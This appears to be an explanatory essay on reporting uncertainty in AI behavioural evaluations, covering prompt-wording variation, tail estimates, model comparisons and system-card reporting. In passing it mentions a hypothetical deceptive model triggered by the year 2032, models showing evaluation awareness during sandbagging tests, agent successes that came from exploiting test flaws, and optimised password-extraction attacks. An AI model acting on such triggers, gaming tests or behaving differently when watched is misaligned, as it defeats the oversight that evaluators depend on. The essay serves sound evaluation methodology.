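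Schwarzer and Niekum got worse results with real prompts. They took toxic prompts from WildChat and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the maximum probability for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for 2,050 prompts, made from a sample of 250, was too low by a factor of about 60.

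The test and deployment prompts in that example came from a random split of the same set, so a change in users cannot explain the error. Schwarzer and Niekum identify two other possible causes. The tail may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that has much higher rates than the rest. They illustrated the second problem with an artificial game in which users try to extract a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted only to ordinary prompts cannot predict the effect of these attacks.

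This may also explain why Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random error alone tends to push up a line fitted through the top ten scores. A single language model wrote all the queries for each misuse topic from the same instructions, so the queries probably included fewer unusual kinds of prompt than real traffic does.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when this is false. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large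 enough. Checking that test queries resemble real ones on average therefore gives little information about the highest rates.

Ordinary use also changes over time. In OpenAI's data, the rates of many misbehaviours varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though Williams and colleagues warn that system prompt updates may explain some of this. Forecasts based on recent conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on older conversations from WildChat.

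People who want a model to misbehave cause a more serious change, because they learn from each other. Suppose one user in ten million would find a wording that works half the time. Among a million users, this wording would cause 0.05 cases of misbehaviour on average. If someone posts it online and 1,000 people copy it, it will cause about 500. Extrapolating from earlier queries cannot predict this increase, because the wording's share of the traffic depends on what people do after someone finds it.

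The trigger for a rare failure may also be something that no past query contains. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that examining a model's internal workings is more promising for such cases than testing its replies, but the experiments he describes used very small models, with one to four layers.

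### The average, a high quantile and the worst wording found

A rate for "bad wordings" can mean several things. Suppose people use 1,000 wordings of a request equally often, and the behaviour rate is 0% for 940 of them, 20% for 40, 60% for 19 and 95% for the last one.

| Quantity | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over wordings | 2% | How often will the behaviour occur in ordinary use? |
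| 95th percentile | 20% | What rate do the worst 5% of wordings reach or exceed? |
| 99th percentile | 60% | What rate do the worst 1% of wordings reach or exceed? |
| Worst wording found by search | Up to 95% | How bad can it get for someone who looks for a weakness? |

All four figures describe the same model. Reporting 95% as the risk to an ordinary user overstates that risk almost fiftyfold, and reporting 2% as the risk from attackers badly understates it.

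An evaluator needs many wordings to estimate a high quantile. By the calculation for missed wordings, they need 299 for a 95% chance that the highest result is in the top 1%. The highest result from ten wordings is often closer to the 90th percentile than the 99th, and it doesn't estimate a fixed quantity, because it tends to rise as the evaluator adds more wordings.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each query in a small benchmark, had people correct them, and tested seven models on the originals and paraphrases. The score was the chance that a judge would prefer the model's reply to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B averaged 29% over all eleven wordings, but 9% on the worst wording of each query and 55% on the best. The worst score fell as they included more wordings, from 29% with one to 14% with five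 and 9% with eleven. Cao and colleagues considered this stable enough to stop at ten paraphrases, but the eleventh wording still lowered the score by half a percentage point.

Performance of 9% is also unlikely, because the user would have to happen to choose the worst wording for every query. The figure is useful as a lower limit on performance with these paraphrases.

Sampling noise makes the worst wording look worse than it is. If ten wordings all have a true rate of 16% and the evaluator runs each 20 times, the highest measured rate will average about 29%. The evaluator can correct for this by running the apparent worst wording again and reporting only the new results.

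Cao and colleagues found no shortcut for identifying the worst wording of a prompt. The worst wording was the same for all the Llama models in only 2% of cases, and almost never for all seven models tested. Neither the models' internal states nor how predictable a prompt was to them reliably identified it. Llama-2-70B chose correctly between its own best and worst prompts 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

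Average results can be fairly stable in newer models, but they do not show how a model does on the worst wording of each prompt. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models handle long-term memories about users, compared 50 original samples with paraphrases and found that average failure rates mostly changed little. The rate at which information leaked into unrelated topics fell from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet but rose from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that stable average accuracy can hide changed answers when prompts contain irrelevant context, including for GPT-5.5. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) took questions that models originally answered correctly and counted a failure if any of five paraphrases produced a wrong answer. Stronger models usually did better on a single paraphrase but still failed on some questions.

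A model has more chances to fail on five paraphrases than on one, so any report of a worst-of-five rate should also include the rate for a single paraphrase.

### When to report a searched-for maximum

A search for bad wordings tries many prompts, keeps those that come closest to failure and varies them further. It therefore deliberately oversamples dangerous wordings, much as breeding selects the perturbations that grow fastest. If the search finds a prompt with a 95% behaviour rate, that figure is the probability of the behaviour over repeated runs of that prompt. It is not the probability of the behaviour in deployment, because the search does not measure how often people will use the prompt. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong prompts.

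A search for severe results can also estimate their probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts from a stated distribution and keep the fraction with the most severe results, say a tenth. They make small random changes to these prompts, reject any change that lowers the severity below the level already reached, and repeat. If two rounds each keep a tenth and 30% of the final prompts pass the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

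The method estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long replies, using as few as 200 evaluations. However, it builds prompts by choosing tokens near random points in another model's embedding space, so the prompts are unlikely to resemble real requests. The estimates also changed substantially with the choice of that other model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as a controlled way to compare models, not as rates to expect in deployment.

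The rate for the worst wording found is still the right number to use when the people of concern can also search for wordings. Someone seeking weapons instructions will try many wordings rather than draw one at random, keep what works, and need to succeed only once. Even a low rate on their best wording may be enough, because a prompt that works in 0.15% of runs has a 78% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts. Limits on repeated attempts can therefore matter as much as the rate.

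The maximum found by a search is also the right number for testing a claim that a model never does something, since one confirmed counterexample disproves it. A failed search doesn't prove the claim, because the searcher may have had too little time or skill. The maximum is informative only when reported with the search method, the number of prompts tried and the searcher's level of access. For example, an evaluator who stops after 100 prompts has learned little about what an attacker could find with a million.

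## Writing the uncertainty into an evaluation report

Most people who read an evaluation report want to know how a model will behave on inputs the evaluator never tried. The sentence "the model agreed with a user's false claim in 16% of runs" doesn't help them much, because the runs could have used one wording or ten, and the rate on their own customers' wordings could be far higher or lower. One more paragraph is usually enough to report how many wordings the evaluator tested and how much the rate might differ on others.

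### What to put in the report

The table lists what a reader needs, filled in for the ten-wording example with a few invented details.

| Item | What to state | Ten-wording example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The event and the scoring rule | Agreement with a user's false claim, scored yes or no |
| Population of inputs | The kind of task, where runs begin and which safeguards are on | One false claim in the first message of a chat, with normal safeguards |
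| Wordings | Their number and source, the kinds of change, and who checked the meaning | Ten paraphrases by the evaluators, checked by two readers |
| Runs per wording | The number, and the share that the scorer could not read | 20, all readable |
| Average rate | The rate, its interval and what the interval covers | 16%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 29% for similar wordings |
| Range | The lowest and highest rates for single wordings | 0% to 60% |
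| Tail | A high quantile, or the worst result of a search and the number of prompts tried | No estimate, because ten wordings are too few |
| Horizon | For agents and long conversations, the turn at which runs stop predicting each other | Does not apply to a single reply |
| Verification | Results on prompts from another source | None yet |
| Fixed settings | Model version, temperature, system prompt, harness and judge | The same for all 200 runs |

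A report with only a single figure might read:

> The model agreed with the user's false claim in 16% of runs.

The fuller version could read:

> The model agreed with the user's false claim in 16% of runs. The 95% interval for the average over similar wordings is 3% to 29%, and rates for single wordings ranged from 0% to 60%. The evaluators wrote ten paraphrases of one request and ran each 20 times. Two readers confirmed that the right reply was the same for all ten. The model version, system prompt, temperature and judge stayed the same. Ten wordings are too few to estimate the rate on the worst 5% of wordings. Nobody has yet compared these results with real users' requests.

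The interval and the range need separate explanations, because many readers will take "3% to 29%" to mean that no wording exceeds 29%, when the interval covers only the average. The range also reflects sampling noise. A wording with 12 cases in 20 runs could have a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, and one with no cases could have a true rate of up to about 14%. The range also tends to widen as the evaluator tests more wordings, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were tested.

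UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of an international network of government AI institutes agree that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. Weather forecasting offers two ways to make uncertainty easier to understand. Forecasters turn an ensemble into the chance of an event that people care about, such as gales. An evaluator can write that the model agreed with the false claim more than 30% of the time on two of the ten wordings, provided the 30% threshold was chosen in advance. Forecasters also compare the spread with its recent average for the same place and lead time. An evaluator who has tested many behaviours could report whether a spread of 17 points is normal for this model or unusually large.

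### What existing guidance asks for

Reporting uncertainty estimates is already standard advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which has members from nine countries and the European Union, regards these estimates as critical. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends reporting standard errors or intervals and running several trials of each test item.

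ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for the network, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The interval estimates how the model would score on a different set of similar questions.

Such an interval can still leave out the effect of wording. If all 100 questions share an instruction such as "Reply with one letter", adding questions only narrows the interval around the result for that instruction, as in Messing's simulation. The Canadian institute warns that the writing style of prompts can determine results, but recommends describing the style rather than testing several styles.

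NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST's statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In its tests, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their success varied more between table questions. An evaluator who rewords prompts also needs to define the average over wordings and state whether the interval covers it.

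NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also announced a draft practical guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. In a passage of the draft quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST warns that changes in prompt format may cause random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis does not cover.

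The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure this variation and to report performance under reworded inputs and changed environments, the variance of each task's results across runs, and the worst outcomes. Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which each task was run five times. Agents often coped well with technical failures such as timeouts, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Among the sources of guidance discussed here, only these researchers clearly ask evaluators to report the effect of rewording.

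*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For each result, evaluators must report suitable summary statistics, usually the mean and maximum, with an interval or another measure of uncertainty. Full credit also requires the number of runs. Evaluators must also report results under other test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that they tested none. They can still get full credit if they explain why they tested none, so a report based on a single wording can satisfy the standard.

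One of the standard's invented examples does involve wording. A model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run, which used a more academic framing. The example's interval is 42.1% to 52.5%, which matches two standard errors either side of the average for ten runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points (2 × 8.2/√10 ≈ 5.2). The interval therefore describes repeats of the same test, and a reader could not use it to predict the score if everyone adopted the academic framing.

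OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results. The list includes neither intervals nor rewording, but it covers errors that an interval would not reflect. For example, the evaluation organisation METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Repeating the same tests would have made the 13-hour estimate look more certain without correcting this error.

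Most of this guidance is about capabilities, which may explain why it covers rewording so briefly. An evaluator testing whether a model can do something should look for a prompt that works because, as NAAIMES points out, a poor prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. Variation between prompts is then something to remove by tuning. But when an evaluator is measuring how often a model will flatter or deceive its users, the variation is part of the result, because users will not tune their prompts to get the best behaviour.

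NAAIMES excludes tests of such tendencies from its guide, and OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outside evaluators should conduct them. *In other words*, for which ARENA participants reworded tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, gives more direct advice. It argues that people who test alignment should take rewording seriously, even though most of its results were inconsistent.

### What recent system cards report

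AI developers publish many of their own test results in system cards, which can be very long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card for those two models, reports that the card is more than 200 pages long. Few readers will search a document that long for an uncertainty interval, so the interval belongs in the sentence that gives the result.

In Anthropic's broadest behavioural test, the automated audit, one language model questions the model under test and another scores its behaviour on about 30 scales. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions for each model, using about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The questioning model can write the system prompt, play the user and restart the conversation, so the wording varies from session to session.

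This is more varied than a fixed list of prompts, but it does not isolate the effect of wording. Two sessions on the same scenario can differ because of sampling noise or because the questioner changed its wording or strategy. To separate these causes, Anthropic could replay some conversations exactly and reword others without changing their content.

An interval for the audit should treat the scenario as the unit. With two sessions per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1.5 times what 2,300 independent sessions would give, so the interval should be about 22% wider. It would still apply only to scenarios like Anthropic's, which concentrate on unusual situations, and not to ordinary conversations.

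OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding tool. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If employees wrote these tasks in the course of their work, the simulation includes much natural variation in wording. It would then give a good average over such requests, but not the spread of results for any single request.

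The precision of "half as many" depends on the number of flags more than on the number of tasks. For independent counts a and b, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio a/b runs from

(a/b) × exp(−1.96√(1/a + 1/b)) to (a/b) × exp(1.96√(1/a + 1/b)).

A reader needs both flag counts, because the width of the interval depends on them. If Astra had 50 flags and Sol had 100, the interval would be 0.36 to 0.70, which is good evidence of an improvement. With 10 and 20 flags, it would be 0.23 to 1.07, and the two models might not differ.

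Some errors affect every run in the same direction, so an interval computed from the runs will not account for them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra warns that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what the alignment results show about behaviour outside tests. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of samples. Evaluators should report the share of runs with these signs alongside the behaviour rate for each wording.

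Developers can describe this kind of uncertainty only in words or as a probability based on judgement. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, refers to "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents in cyber tests. This wording is honest, but readers can't check later whether the amount of uncertainty was right. If developers instead stated the probability that a specific kind of incident would occur within six months, readers could score the forecast.

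Outside researchers have begun to compare system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is, and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. Reviews like this could also record whether each behavioural rate comes with an interval, what the interval covers and how many wordings the developer tried.

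### Comparing models

Comparisons between models are especially sensitive to wording because the differences are often small. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) showed this in *One prompt is not enough* for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search and sort them by meaning. Many of these models accept a short instruction describing the task. The researchers tested six of them on 11 tasks from a public leaderboard, with about 40 instructions per task.

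Scores usually varied moderately, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) between 2% and 6%. But for the BGE family of models, it reached 30% to 45% on some tasks. Most models' published scores were above the median across all the instructions, although some BGE scores were far below it.

The model bge-large came fifth of six with the default instructions. It rose to third when it had the best instruction for each task and the other models kept their defaults. A developer could produce this change without intending to cheat, by reporting the instruction that worked best during development. Any of the six models could come first when it had its best instructions and the others had their worst, including bge-small, which came last by default. That result is an upper limit, because it requires one person to choose the instructions for every model.

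All six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and none of them generates text. The effects may therefore differ in size for chatbots, but anyone evaluating a chatbot can certainly still choose a favourable prompt.

Choosing the best prompt for each model can be unreliable too. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of three small language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It repeated each ranking on five random draws of 50, 100 or 200 questions. The models always output their most probable token, so changes in the rankings came mainly from the choice of questions.

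For Qwen2.5-7B on 200 MMLU questions, the prompt rankings from different draws had an average correlation of 0.86, but four different prompts came first across the five draws. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt came first in each draw. Poor prompts stayed near the bottom, while the good ones scored so closely that a few questions could change their order. A report based on so few questions should therefore name a group of good prompts rather than a single best one.

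Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest value of

average score − z × σ/√K,

where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores over K draws and z sets the penalty for variation. They used z = 1 and tested each choice on a draw they had left out. In the best case, the rule raised Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 22.8% to 31.2%. Over all 18 combinations of model, test and sample size, it did better than the plain average in six, worse in four and equally well in eight. The differences were mostly small compared with the variation between draws, so this is weak evidence for the rule.

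It is better to compare two models by running both on the same wordings and reporting the interval for the difference. Suppose a second model agrees with the false claim in 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 of 20 runs on the ten wordings, in the same order as the first model's 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 12. The second model never has the higher rate, and the average difference is 6 points, with an interval of about 1 to 11 points. A reader who saw only the separate intervals might conclude that the test cannot distinguish the models, because the second model's average of 10% has an interval of 2% to 18%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's 3% to 29%.

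Pairing works here because a wording that makes one model agree tends to affect the other too, and the subtraction removes this shared effect. The result still needs caution because one wording accounts for 5 of the 12 additional cases. Publishing the difference for every wording would show this.

Overlapping intervals can mislead even when the comparison is unpaired. ISED gives scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 as an example of a small lead that may mean nothing, which is correct for 100 questions. With 830 and 870 out of 1,000, the two 95% intervals still overlap slightly, from 84.8% to 85.2%, but the difference is 2.5 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that the second model is better.

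### The cost of more wordings

Many evaluators have little money or time, but they can test several wordings without adding runs. The same 200 runs can all use one wording or be divided among 40, and the only extra work is writing and checking the wordings.

An evaluator can start testing a benchmark's sensitivity to instruction templates without any additional runs. With 500 questions and ten templates, the evaluator can randomly assign 50 questions to each template, which makes the overall score an average over templates. Each template's score has a standard error of up to 7 points, so only large effects will show, such as a template whose answers the scorer cannot read. The evaluator can investigate any such effect with more runs.

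Starting small also fits the advice of the French evaluation institute, INESIA. As UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it, evaluators should first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then begin with light tests and go deeper if these show a reason to. If every plausible rate would lead to the same decision, ten wordings may be enough, but the report should still give the wide interval that results from so few.

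### Flattering choices of wording

An evaluator can make a model look safer by adding harmless wordings. Suppose the evaluator adds ten to the ten-wording example, and the model never agrees with the false claim on any of them. The average falls from 16% to 8%, and the interval becomes 1% to 15%. Its upper limit is now below the original average, although the model hasn't changed.

This problem also affects reports that use a single wording, where the choice is harder to see and critics have no list of wordings to examine. Evaluators can limit their freedom to choose by fixing the rule for generating wordings in advance and having someone with no stake in the result draw wordings at random. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters more when they also choose the prompts.

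NAAIMES's rules for tuning prompts also apply to choosing wordings. It recommends that evaluators record the settings they tried and discarded, and divide the test items into three separate sets. A handful of items are for exploration, and typically 70% to 80% are for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result.

If a report publishes every wording, developers may train later models on those prompts, deliberately or not, and the prompts can then no longer test how a model handles new ones. ISED therefore recommends keeping part of a test set private. Some wordings are also dangerous to publish because they reliably extract harmful information. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including its statement in the report. The public version can still list the rate for every wording without printing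 the wordings.

### Intervals that hide a dangerous tail

A narrow interval can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model always refuses a request on 990 of 1,000 wordings and always complies on the other ten, its average compliance rate is 1%, with an interval of 0.4% to 1.6%. Both numbers are correct, but a user who chooses one of the ten wordings will get the harmful reply every time. Testing more wordings would narrow the interval, but the model would still comply on those ten.

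An evaluation report should give a tail estimate as a separate result. Researchers at Princeton University also want reports to show how severe the failures were, because an agent that occasionally formats a table badly should not get the same score as one that occasionally deletes a database.

In misuse evaluations, the cost of a success may be easier to understand than its probability. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure repeated attempts. If one attempt costs $2 and works 1% of the time, each success costs an attacker about $200 on average. Readers can compare $200 with what an attacker could afford, whereas a 1% success rate may sound negligible.

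### Decisions that need a yes or no

An interval of 3% to 29% can inform a company's decision about a model, even though the company must either release it or not. Weather forecasters can likewise give a harbour master a 40% chance of gales. The harbour master then decides whether to close the harbour by weighing that chance, the cost of closing and the damage a storm would do.

The same reasoning applies when a model's mistakes are frequent and their costs add up. If a person can check a reply for $1, and an unchecked mistake costs $10 on average, checking every reply saves money when the probability of a mistake exceeds 10%. At a rate of 16%, the company should check. But the interval shows that the true average could be as low as 3%, and checking would then waste money. A company that expects millions of replies would probably benefit from testing more wordings first.

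When harm is severe or irreversible, the average is a poor basis for the decision. A more cautious rule compares the threshold with the whole interval. Suppose a company will release a model only if its average rate is below 20%. Under the cautious rule, it releases the model if the upper limit is below 20%, holds it back if the lower limit is above 20%, and otherwise runs more tests. The interval in the ten-wording example is 3% to 29%, so the company would run more tests. If the average stayed at 16% and the spread did not change, testing about 84 wordings would reduce the margin to 4 points and lower the upper limit to 20%.

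The tests may still be inconclusive when time runs out, so the company should decide in advance what to do in that case. Otherwise, people under pressure to release will be tempted to treat an inconclusive result as a pass. For behaviours where one bad wording can cause serious harm, the threshold should apply to a tail estimate instead of the average.

A report can also state how far a yes-or-no conclusion is from the threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 states that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and is "not close to substituting for" Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Readers can infer that a modest error in the tests would probably not change the conclusion. For a measured rate, the interval gives this information numerically.

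The threshold depends on how people will use the model. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to work alone. If a report gives only the evaluator's verdict, readers who plan a different use will not have the number they need to decide for themselves.
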